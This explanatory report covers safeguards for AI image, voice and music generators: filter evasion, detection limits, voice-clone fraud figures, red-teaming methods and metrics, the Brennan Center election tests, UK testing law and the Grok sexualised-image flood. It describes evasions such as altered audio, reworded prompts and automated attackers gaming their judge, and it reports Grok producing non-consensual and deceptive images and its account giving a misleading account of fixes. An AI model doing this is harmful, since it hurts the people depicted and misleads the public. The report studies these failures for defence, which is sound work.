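Streaming sites can look for these disguises by transcribing uploaded audio and moderating the transcript, but small changes to the sound easily defeated this check. Companies that run the models can instead check the text that such a model produces alongside its audio, which caught 57% to 93% of the attacks, depending on the case. This method doesn't depend on another program transcribing the sound correctly, but only the provider has the text, so it has to run the check before releasing the audio.

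OpenAI's combined checks on pictures did somewhat better in its own test, but the attacks were different, so the results don't show which medium is safer. Research on pictures is further along. Schramowski and colleagues published a set of hostile prompts for pictures in 2022, while Chen and colleagues describe their late-2025 study as the first on text-to-speech misuse to focus on harmful words. There is especially little evidence on over-refusal for speech, although a villain's lines in a novel or a documentary about a dictator could easily trigger a filter.

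Dictators' speeches are a problem for these filters. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes neo-Nazi networks using cloned voices to make videos of Hitler's speeches in English. By September 2024, these videos had drawn more than 50 million views, according to the research group ISD. A filter could recognise the speeches, but a history teacher might have a good reason to use the same words. Refusing to clone Hitler's voice seems a better rule, because the teacher would lose little by using an actor or a stock voice.

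Speech is easier to check than pictures in one respect, because the words carry much of the meaning and text classifiers are well developed. Consent is harder to handle for voices than for pictures. A picture service can refuse every sexual image of a real person and still be useful, but a voice-cloning service sells ordinary sentences in real people's voices, so it can't refuse them all.

### Detecting synthetic speech

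If the generator's maker fails to stop a fake, someone else may still be able to recognise it. A detector is usually a classifier trained on real and synthetic recordings. It detects small traces that generators leave, for example in the highest frequencies, the timing of sounds or the breaths between phrases.

These traces change with each new generator, so a detector can do well on its training examples and badly on newer fakes. Chen and colleagues found that leading detectors underperformed on high-quality speech from the commercial systems the team had attacked. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a 2025 study by Chandra and colleagues, tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated online. The detectors' scores on a standard measure of telling fake from real were 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for pictures than in earlier tests.

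Detection is even harder on telephone calls, because ordinary phone lines discard the higher frequencies. Fakes are also rare among calls, so most alarms would be false, as with filters for pictures. If one call in 10,000 is fake, a detector that misclassifies 5% of real calls and 5% of fake ones will raise more than 500 false alarms for every fake it catches. A bank might use the detector's score to decide which callers to ask an extra question, but it couldn't hang up on everyone the detector flagged.

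Companies can recognise their own output more reliably if they add a watermark to the sound. Consumer Reports recommended that they do this and offer a public tool for checking recordings. A journalist could use the tool to check a suspicious file, but it wouldn't help a grandparent in the middle of a call or identify speech from a generator that adds no watermark.

The people who saw through these calls mostly relied on something other than the sound of the voice. One grandmother told Consumer Reports that the voice was exactly right, but the caller didn't call her "Gramma Beth" as her grandson always did. The mother in Minnesota checked a location app and saw that her daughter was at home. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion similarly advises families to agree on a safe word. Someone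 in a panic may forget to ask for it, but it is free and works however good the clone is.

### What fake calls cost

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the best official source on losses, though it counts only what people reported. In 2025 the bureau received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Very little of that came from fake relatives:

| Type of fraud involving AI | Reported losses, 2025 |
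|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million |
| Fraudulent business emails and payment requests | $30 million |
| Romance and other false relationships, including calls from "relatives" | $19 million |
| Calls from "relatives" in distress alone | Over $5 million |

The first two rows combine cloned voices with fake videos and AI-written messages, so they don't measure losses from voice cloning alone. The distress calls made up about 0.6% of the total.

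The true figure for distress calls could be higher or lower. The FBI says many victims don't realise that AI was involved, and people who feel foolish may never report a loss. But a frightened parent can also mistake a human actor for their child, then blame AI after reading about cloning. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) points out that the scam is older than the technology. There are no comparable FBI figures for AI-related complaints from earlier years, so the new count can't show a trend.

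Discussions of voice cloning often cite much larger numbers. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, recorded $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2025, but that total includes scams that didn't use AI. A 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, cited by IT Brew, found that 25% of 7,000 people had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Dozens of people can know the same victim, so the result is a poor measure of how many people scammers called.

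Voice impersonation also does harm beyond financial loss. The mother in Minnesota lost no money, but said her daughter's crying voice "shook me for a long time". Impersonating officials can have consequences that fraud totals don't include. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* cites the impersonation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio as a threat to national security.

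### Hateful songs

A music generator usually works from a description of a style, and many let users supply their own lyrics. The maker can run those lyrics through a text classifier before generating the song. But what listeners hear may differ from the submitted text, so a careful maker would also transcribe the finished recording and check the transcript. Transcription is less reliable for singing than for speech, especially over loud music.

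Singers' voices need a separate check. Suno, one of the largest music generators, said in 2024 that it didn't allow prompts naming artists. This helps with direct requests, but a generator may still produce a familiar voice from a description of the style. The maker could separate the singing from the accompaniment and compare the voice with those of known singers, though this might block people who merely sound like them. In 2023, a song with cloned voices of Drake and the Weeknd went viral before most services had any such check.

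Lyric filters have failed. ADL's *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* describes users who exchanged tips for avoiding Suno's moderation and then shared songs that were racist or glorified the Holocaust. Lopes (2024), in *Melodies of Malice*, found far-right groups using both Suno and its competitor Udio, and notes that music has long drawn people into extremism. These reports document examples but don't measure how often the filters fail.

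The songs' effect on listeners is harder to show. VOX-Pol's *Understanding How AI Fuels the Creation and Spread of Extremist Music* cites reporting by The Guardian that Suno songs in Facebook groups may have contributed to far-right violence in Britain in 2024. The link is uncertain because people who join such groups are often already committed, and false rumours were also driving the violence.

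A Dutch song against housing asylum seekers shows how far AI-made political music can spread. Someone using the name JW "Broken Veteran" released it in October 2025, and it topped Spotify's global viral chart the next month (Down, 2025, *Three AI-generated songs top Spotify and Billboard charts*). *AI-generated hate songs took 8 of 10 spots* (Wieduwilt) reports that AI-made far-right songs held eight of the top ten places on the Dutch version of that chart. Viral charts reflect sudden growth, but the song also reached number five in the main Dutch singles chart, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wij zeggen nee, nee, nee, tegen een AZC*.

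The song had already found an audience when DistroKid, the company that had delivered it to streaming services, removed it on 11 November without the creator's approval. Brussels Signal (2025) compares the case with an anti-migrant French song that went viral in 2024 before TikTok deleted it.

Even a lyric filter that worked perfectly might not have stopped the Dutch song. Critics called the lyrics xenophobic, but legal political parties also oppose asylum centres, and a generator's maker that blocked every song opposing them would be taking a side in an election issue. Makers' rules should distinguish attacks on migrants as people from objections to a policy. Some songs will be hard to classify, and those need a human reviewer who knows the language and the politics.

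Streaming services can limit the reach of songs that the generators' makers fail to block, but their recommendation systems may spread them instead. Headphonesty's *Spotify’s Algorithm Keeps Recommending AI Songs With Hateful Lyrics, Users Report* (2026) explains that a track can be recommended because it sounds like 1950s holiday music, without any check on its lyrics. In September 2025, Spotify announced rules against spam, impersonation and deception, but a hateful song in an invented voice, openly released as AI music, could comply with all three.

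## Testing the safeguards and reading the results

Makers can't tell how often their safeguards fail from the design alone, so someone has to send requests to the finished system and count what gets through. The best-known part of this testing is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, but a good test also includes requests that don't try to get around the safeguards.

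### How to run a test

The tester starts by turning the written policy into yes-or-no questions that two people would probably answer the same way. A rule against "deceptive election images" is too vague, so the tester could ask whether a picture looks like a photograph or a genuine document, whether it shows an election event that never happened, and whether it lacks a label that viewers would notice. A picture breaks the rule only if all three answers are yes, so a cartoon about ballot fraud passes.

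Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, wrote strict criteria for judging pictures from commercial generators. They revised these during small trial runs, then froze them before the main comparisons. Testers who keep adjusting the criteria after that point can unintentionally choose the result.

Next, the tester gathers three kinds of requests. Ordinary requests show whether the generator makes disturbing pictures that nobody asked for. Borderline requests, such as one for a surgical diagram, are allowed but resemble forbidden ones, so they measure over-refusal. Hostile requests measure what a determined user can get. A generator that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of hostile requests.

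Some of the hostile test prompts should stay secret, even from the staff who fix the problems. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that companies often block prompts that worked in the past. A generator can therefore improve on familiar prompts without becoming much safer against new ones.

The tester then runs each request several times, because every picture starts from different noise. The record should include the model's version and settings, since one product can have several levels of protection. OpenAI, for example, gives developers two moderation levels for its GPT Image models. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe the lower one as much more permissive, so developers can learn little about one level from testing the other.

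A large test produces too many pictures for people to review, so an automated judge usually scores them and people check a sample. That sample has to include pictures the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones can't show how many violations it missed. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 5,000 pictures and people confirm that all 50 are violations. If people also find 5 violations in a random 500 of the pictures it passed, there are probably about 50 among all 4,950, which means the judge missed about half of the violations.

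People disagree too. A common measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much reviewers agree beyond chance. If pairs of reviewers agree on 70% of pictures and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. When the *RISE* team labelled about 1,300 pictures, kappa was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, 0.34 to 0.38 for graphic violence, self-injury and suicide, and only 0.24 for hate. With agreement that low, a gap of a few points between two generators on hateful content may only reflect who labelled the pictures. The best remedy is to rewrite the questions until reviewers agree more often.

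After fixing a problem, the maker should repeat the whole test, including the ordinary and borderline requests, because a stricter filter may block legitimate requests from a nurse or a film-maker. The maker should also add new hostile requests, since passing the old ones shows only that the fix works on the cases that prompted it.

### Who does the testing

A generator's makers have the best access for testing it. They can switch off some safeguards to test others, as OpenAI did with Sora 2, and can see which filter stopped each request. But they also have the strongest interest in a favorable result, and they decide what to publish.

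Hired experts bring knowledge that a maker's own staff may lack. A specialist in extremism may recognise a symbol that others would take for decoration, and a native speaker can test slang that an English-speaking team might not think of. But experts work more slowly than software, and their contracts may limit what they can say in public.

Automated systems can make thousands of attempts by using one model to write requests and another to judge the results. But the program searching for failures learns to satisfy the judge, whether or not the pictures break any rule. In one run, the attack's success rate was 100% according to its own judge, but 0% when Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored it with a judge they had checked against people's labels.

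Outside auditors can test generators without the maker's cooperation. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself You Can Too*, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six generators to place fifteen public figures at a protest. They ranged from Grok, which allowed almost anything, to Sora, which was highly restricted. Auditors can show such differences but usually can't explain them. NewsGuard found that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa+, repeated no false claims in response to any of three types of prompt. It was hard to say why Alexa+ performed differently from OpenAI's and Google's assistants, or what they should copy, because the three companies don't fully disclose how their guardrails work.

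### What the work does to testers

Some people have to look at the worst pictures, whoever runs the test. The evidence on how this affects them comes mainly from similar jobs. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to US content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In 2023 TIME reported that Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI described lasting distress. People who test generators may see less of this material than full-time moderators do, but they prompt the generator to make it, which some may find harder.

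Employers can let testers opt out of certain subjects, limit their hours, and pay for counselling. They can also blur the pictures and let reviewers reveal only the parts they need, which Das, Dang and Lease (2020) found reduced the emotional impact without making reviewers slower or less accurate. An automated judge reduces how many pictures people have to see, though people still have to check its judgments.

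Government testing rules may eventually require some protection for researchers. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists researchers' wellbeing among the things new British testing safeguards will cover.

### Attack success rate

Most tests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in forbidden content:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

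The formula doesn't define an attempt. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 hostile prompts and requests four pictures for each. The service refuses 800 of the prompts. Of the other 200, 40 produce at least one forbidden picture, for a total of 50 forbidden pictures. The success rate is 4% if every prompt counts as an attempt, 20% if only accepted prompts count, and 6.25% if each picture counts. A company would prefer to report the lowest figure, and a firm selling security tests might prefer the highest.

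The choice of judge can matter even more. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several judges with people's labels on pictures from DALL-E 3. NudeNet is a nudity detector that earlier studies often used, and InternVL2 is a general model that can interpret pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had the researchers' strict criteria to work from. The last column follows from the other two:

| Judge | Flags that were right | Violations caught | Flags for every 100 real violations |
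|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% | 8% | 12 |
| InternVL2 | 35% | 79% | 226 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 70% | 104 |

If 10% of the pictures in such a sample really broke the rule, NudeNet would put the rate at about 1%, InternVL2 at 23% and Gemini at 10%. Gemini gets the total nearly right partly because its mistakes cancel out. In a sample of 1,000 pictures, it would miss 30 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag 34 harmless pictures.

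Weak judges help explain some of the alarming figures in earlier research. In another run that the researchers rescored, NudeNet had counted a success for 17 of 33 prompts, or 52%. The stricter judge accepted only 3 pictures from 990 attempts, or 0.3%. Comparing these percentages exaggerates the fall, because the first counts prompts and the second counts attempts. The 3 pictures came from at most 3 prompts, so the success rate per prompt fell from 52% to no more than 9%.

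Studies also define harm differently. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried to make misleading election pictures in 160 test runs on four generators, and reported that the safeguards failed in 41% of them. Each run began with a plain request, followed by a version reworded to avoid the safeguards, and counted as a failure if either produced a realistic, misleading picture. If both versions had the same independent chance of working, that chance would have been about 23%, since 1 − 0.77² is about 41%, but rewording probably worked more often than asking plainly. Counting either version fairly measures what a persistent user can get, but the figure is hard to compare with tests that allow only one request.

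Kharlapenko and colleagues found in September 2026 that recent commercial image models still produced forbidden pictures for up to 13% of prompts. A prompt counted if at least one of three tries produced a forbidden picture. If the tries were independent, 13% per prompt would mean about 4.5% per picture. The human reviewers who confirmed the results were members of the research team, so an outside panel might have judged some pictures differently.

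### One try against many

Because users can keep trying, a low success rate per attempt can give false comfort. At 2% per try, the chance of at least one forbidden picture in 100 independent tries is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If a safeguard fails on 2% of tries and each try is independent, the chance of at least one failure is 18% after 10 tries and 87% after 100. Someone who has downloaded a model may be able to make 100 tries in an evening, so a maker that plans to release one should pay little attention to the single-try rate. That rate is more meaningful for a hosted service, which can interrupt the attempts by suspending the account.

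Independence is a strong assumption. A 2% average could also mean that 2% of prompts always work and the rest never do. In that case, repeating one randomly chosen prompt 100 times would give only a 2% chance of success, while trying 100 different random prompts would give about 87%. Real systems are somewhere in between. A tester can find out where by repeating each prompt and reporting both the average success rate per try and the share of prompts that worked at least once.

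Small tests are good at finding broken safeguards, but a clean result from one is weak evidence that a safeguard works. If a safeguard's true failure rate is 3%, a tester will still see no failures in 100 independent tries about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tries without a failure.

To learn how many forbidden pictures people actually make, someone has to count them in real output, as researchers did with Grok's public posts.

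### The Brennan Center's election tests

The Brennan Center for Justice tested fake election material in the spring of 2026 and repeated its tests of six image generators that October, shortly before the US midterm elections. Its researchers began with false claims that recur at every election, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud.

Lawrence Norden, who co-authored the study, described its design in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The team asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence, to see whether someone could produce such material in bulk. Most refused, but Grok wrote them. The researchers then gave the prompts to tools that generate images and other media. Every tool produced some deceptive content, and some tools added convincing, unrequested details, including government seals and real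 officials.

The fakes included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. In October the team ran its picture prompts again. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) summarises the changes, and Ahmed gives more detail about individual tools:

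| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes | Made cartoons, or refused |
| Gemini | Made fakes with a visible watermark | Made more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fakes | Changed little |

The title of Ahmed and Doyle's report on the second round says that major models are "more willing than ever" to make such pictures. That fits two of the six models. Chance is unlikely to explain the removal of a visible watermark, which is a design decision, or ChatGPT's cartoons, which it drew consistently. Meta AI's change on one prompt is weaker evidence. If the researchers tried the prompt once in each round, a tool that accepts it half the time would refuse in April and accept in October a quarter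 of the time.

The tests also showed gaps that a single success rate would hide. In the first round, ChatGPT's slower mode would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and it refused to remove the label, but the fast mode removed it on request. By October, the slower mode refused to make the memo and the fast mode drew a cartoon of it. A company that had tested only the slower mode in the spring would have missed the fast mode's failure.

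Runway, another generator, drew a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked. Ahmed suggests that a refusal may sometimes be better than a substitution that anyone can reverse. But a refusal by Runway would not have stopped a user from going straight to Gemini, so the more important fix is for Gemini to check what an edited picture shows. A test of Runway's picture alone would have recorded a success for the safeguards, which is a good reason to test edits and several tools together.

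The researchers also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were real. Most answered wrongly, even about pictures they had made. Norden told Hendrix that some chatbots credited the fakes to real photographers. Gemini later improved by reading the data attached to each file, and its answers described that data as only one piece of evidence. This is better than a confident guess, since a missing label doesn't prove that a picture is genuine.

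EconoTimes points out that the tests measured how generators responded and can't show how many voters saw such pictures or whether the pictures changed anyone's vote.

### Material that nobody may freely test for

Testers can't use this procedure for CSAM, because each successful attack would create an illegal picture. AISI explains that UK law has banned making or possessing such material in all contexts, so developers and child-protection groups couldn't test models directly and most companies relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warns that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal imagery.

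A maker can test its safeguards against child sexual abuse images without generating any. It can send text to the request filter with the generator disconnected, which shows what the filter refuses but not what the model would draw. It can test whether the model produces sexual pictures of adults, because a model that can't is less likely to produce sexual pictures of children. It can also test with a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did with pictures of children wearing glasses. An organisation that is legally allowed to hold abuse images can run the maker's output classifier on them.

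Each substitute tests one part of the system, so the whole system can fail even if every part passes. Tests for other content can also produce illegal pictures by accident. So before they start, testers need legal advice and a plan for stopping the run, restricting access to the files and reporting what they found.

The UK has created a legal route to direct testing through a defence for authorised testers, which the government proposed in November 2025. It covers CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Hanson (2025), the responsible Home Office minister, says in the letter *Crime and Policing Bill* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing for any of the three. For fake nudes of adults, testers can avoid part of the problem by using invented faces, but tests with invented faces can't show whether a filter protects real public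 figures. The defence also covers tests of whether a chatbot gives advice on grooming children.

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* sets out how authorisation would work. The Secretary of State chooses the testers, who may include government staff, and can attach conditions to their permission, suspend it or withdraw it. Testers may have to pay fees that cover the cost of the scheme, and could face a criminal fine for breaking the conditions. Parliament has to approve the regulations that create the defence, but it doesn't vote on individual testers. This lets ministers authorise someone quickly when a new kind of generator appears, but the public depends on them to choose testers well.

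An authorised tester could investigate whether a tool can produce prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that testers could assess models before release, and that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The powers in the memorandum allow testing but don't require makers to do it, so a careless company could choose not to apply.

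The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* itself, ministers decide when most of the remaining parts come into force. The defence protects only people whom the Secretary of State has authorised, so a company can't begin such tests just because the Act has passed.

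AISI acknowledges that even thorough testing before release can't prevent all later misuse, particularly of open-weight models. The wording about adapted tools could help by letting authorised testers examine altered models and add-ons as well as the original release. The people who make those alterations are the least likely to test them.

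## Grok in 2025 and 2026: a generator released with weak safeguards

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). The company also owned the social network X, where people can write to Grok's public account and get a public reply, with a picture if they ask for one. Around New Year 2026, users had Grok make millions of sexualised pictures in less than two weeks, many from photos of women who had not agreed. Because Grok posted these pictures publicly, outsiders could count them, which is rarely possible with a generator.

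### From the first reports to the flood

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in photos on X when users asked, usually by replacing their clothes with a bikini or lingerie. xAI did not fix this. In August it added a "spicy mode" meant for sexual content, according to TechSpot (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate.

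On 24 December Musk announced that people could use Grok to edit pictures posted on X. Harrison Dupré (2026) points out in *Live Coverage* that they could do this without the permission or knowledge of the person who posted the picture. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a CNN report that the abuse followed a meeting at which Musk complained about restrictions on Grok's pictures and videos. This suggests that the safeguards were deliberately weak, though the complaint doesn't show what anyone decided at the meeting.

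Requests for Grok to undress women in pictures multiplied in the last days of December 2025. On December 31, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 pictures in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

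Some users used Grok to humiliate people in other ways. It added a bikini to a picture of the body of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January, and Nazi symbols to pictures of women, including a Holocaust survivor. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among Grok's pictures.

Musk first reacted publicly on 2 January, by laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. The next day he wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI answered reporters with an automated message that read "Legacy Media Lies". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from the Grok account saying that "we" had found lapses in safeguards and were urgently fixing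 them. But the chatbot writes that account's replies, so the post is poor evidence that xAI was fixing anything.

The first restriction, on 9 January, limited pictures from Grok's public account to paying users. It came 16 days after Musk announced the editing feature and eight months after 404 Media's report. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the account from editing photos of real people to show them in bikinis and other revealing clothing.

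### Counting the pictures

The most widely quoted count is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The centre randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures Grok posted over 11 days and used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in a much larger set and another to classify pictures as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to describe 20,000 pictures from the start of the surge. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, followed Grok's output for 24 hours.

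| Who counted | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | A person in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of pictures |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | A photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | A sexualised picture of a woman | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
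| Oh | 5 to 6 January | A sexually suggestive or undressed picture | 6,700 an hour, or 85% |

The centre's estimate works out at about 11,400 sexualised pictures an hour, and Conger and colleagues' at about 8,300. The centre's figure should be higher because it included men and children and counted ordinary swimwear. Oh's count of 6,700 an hour is in the same range. Indicator gives 6,700 as the total for the whole day, but that would be about a thirtieth of the Times' daily average, so the hourly figure is almost certainly right.

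Oh's rate was probably lower because the count missed some pictures or covered a quieter day. If 6,700 pictures an hour were 85% of the output, Grok made about 7,900 an hour in all, while the centre's total implies more than 17,000. Copyleaks, which makes AI-detection tools, reported only about one non-consensual sexualised picture a minute on 31 December, but called this a conservative count of the stream it had observed.

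Chance in drawing the sample hardly affects the figure of 3 million. For a share p found in a random sample of n pictures, the usual 95% range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, sampling error gives a range of 64.3% to 65.7%, which moves the total by about 30,000 either way. Errors by the AI tool could change the total by more. The centre reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of sexualised pictures caught. If the tool caught every sexualised picture, that score would mean about 90% of its flags were right, and the true total would be about 2.7 million. If every flag was right and the tool missed about 10% of the sexualised pictures, the total would be 3.3 million.

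In its sample, the centre found 101 pictures that appeared to show children, a share of 0.505%. That count is small enough for chance to matter. The formula gives a range of 0.41% to 0.60%, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 of the 4.6 million, around a central estimate of 23,338. The range doesn't account for mistakes about age. Reviewers checked by hand that each person was clearly under 18, which probably removed most false alarms but may have excluded older teenagers. Vergnolle writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but the evidence doesn't support this because that figure is the middle of the range, not the minimum. The centre's definition also includes swimwear, so some of these pictures may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

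Bouchaud found a much smaller share. Gemini classified 2% of the 20,000 pictures as showing someone aged 18 or under, and a manual check of those found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the total. That is less than a third of the centre's share, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The two samples overlapped by only four days, and Bouchaud considered only clothing, while the centre also considered poses and situations.

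Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" nude pictures of minors made by Grok. Neither count directly contradicts this, since a picture can sexualise a child who isn't naked. But the IWF had already reported that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children.

### What nobody could see

None of the large counts shows how many people Grok undressed against their will. The centre did not collect the original photos or the prompts, so it couldn't tell an edited photo from a picture of an invented person, or know whether the original photo was already sexualised. Even with the photo and the prompt, a researcher can't tell whether the person consented. Indicator noted that by early January a sizeable part of the visible feed came from adult performers who, for attention, asked Grok to undress them in their own pictures. Some of those performers were AI-generated.

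Two smaller sets of evidence suggest that a large share was still abusive. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts addressed to Grok, and The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of them asked for non-consensual pictures of real women or minors. The sample is small, and that share could depend heavily on how the researcher found the posts.

Bouchaud also examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies to someone else's post or thread, and in 97.5% of the replies, the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every kind of request, of which perhaps only a quarter were for pictures, so they don't measure the rate of abuse. Still, the people who asked for pictures probably weren't mostly editing their own.

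Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of the pictures in Bouchaud's sample. A list of protected celebrities would not have helped most of the people in the other 94%.

### Which guardrails would have helped

Much of this did not require a jailbreak. Bouchaud found that users asked for extremist material in plain terms and that words for clothing and undressing were common in image requests, so a simple list of blocked words would have stopped many of these requests at first. Users would then have found other words, and the list would also have blocked a shop from editing its own swimwear photos.

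But a filter needs a rule to enforce, and xAI's written policy had no clear rule against putting a real adult in a bikini, which a great many users wanted. The policy did already ban pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. xAI's instructions to Grok were looser still. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. A judge model that follows instructions like these will let through requests it could recognise as harmful.

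| What users made | Guardrail most likely to stop it | What else it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of real adults in bikinis or underwear | A ban on removing or reducing a real person's clothing, enforced by comparing the photo with the result | Edits of one's own holiday photos, some fashion work |
| Sexualised pictures that appeared to show children | An age estimate on the uploaded photo and the finished picture, with a low threshold | Some requests involving young-looking adults |
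| Nude pictures of real people on Grok's website | A nudity classifier on every result that began with a photo or a name | Consenting adults' pictures of themselves |
| Extremist propaganda | A language model that judges the request and the picture against a written policy | Some satire and history teaching |

A nudity classifier alone would have missed much of the first group, because people in bikinis aren't nude. Cleaning the training data would also have done little, because the victim's face and body came from the uploaded photo, and there are good reasons for a general-purpose generator to be able to depict swimwear.

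X also had some evidence about consent that most generators lack, because it knew which account had posted each photo. It could have let only that account edit photos of people, or asked that account for permission before anyone else did. A determined user could still have saved the photo and uploaded it again, and people sometimes post photos of others. But most of the abuse happened in replies under women's posts, and this rule would have added a step for everyone who joined in. It would also have blocked many harmless jokes, which is probably why a social network would dislike it.

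Finally, xAI could have kept the pictures out of public view until they passed a check. People could still have made them privately, but the victim's followers would not have seen them under her own post within moments.

### What each restriction changed

The restriction to paying users reduced the number of pictures significantly, according to Conger and colleagues, who give no figure. Paying users could still make the same pictures as before. The restriction also covered only requests to Grok's public account, so for the time being everyone could still use X's edit button and Grok's separate app and website. Virginia's lawyers argue that the change "simply made that generation profitable". That is a bit unfair, since a payment record makes an abuser easier to trace, but a company that believes a feature is being used for abuse should block that use for subscribers too.

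The block of 14 January applied to the content itself. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account afterwards largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had blocked one type of garment, so users could ask for a similar one that wasn't blocked.

The larger gap was that the block applied to only one account. Harrison Dupré lists reports from the following day that Grok's app and website still made photorealistic nudes of real people, including for users in Britain, although X had promised to block such pictures wherever they were illegal. CBS News found on 26 January that users could still use Grok to digitally undress people without their consent. In March xAI also limited image generation in the app and on the website to subscribers.

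In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician still available on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) summarises the investigation and adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. The pictures may have been old, so this finding is better evidence of xAI's failure to remove them than of what Grok would generate that month.

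Tests of Grok have also found gaps in its safeguards. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised pictures of people even after users said the subjects had not consented. The article gives no date or success rate for that test. In The Guardian's hijab tests, published in October, Grok offered to change a woman's dress to underwear.

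The fall in pictures on X cannot all be credited to the restrictions. Indicator predicted in early January that the requests would die down anyway as the trend faded and removals caught up. Nobody seems to have repeated one of the January counts with the same method after the block. For the main measure, a random sample of 1,000 pictures would have been enough to estimate a share near 65% to within 3 percentage points. At the January rate, a sample that small would contain only about five pictures that appear to show children, so a follow-up on those would again need tens of thousands of pictures.

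### Three countries block Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed on the 16th. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safety measures, and Indonesia let Grok resume on 1 February.

The blocks may have put pressure on the company, since X announced its main restriction four days after the first block. But Britain, the European Union, India and California were also pressing it that week, so it's hard to tell whose pressure mattered. All three governments restored access while outsiders were still finding gaps in the safeguards, or soon after. A government that wants more than a promise could make access depend on an independent test of the app, the website and X, repeated some months later.

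### Investigations

Most of the official investigations had not produced a decision by early December 2026:

| Authority | Opened | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
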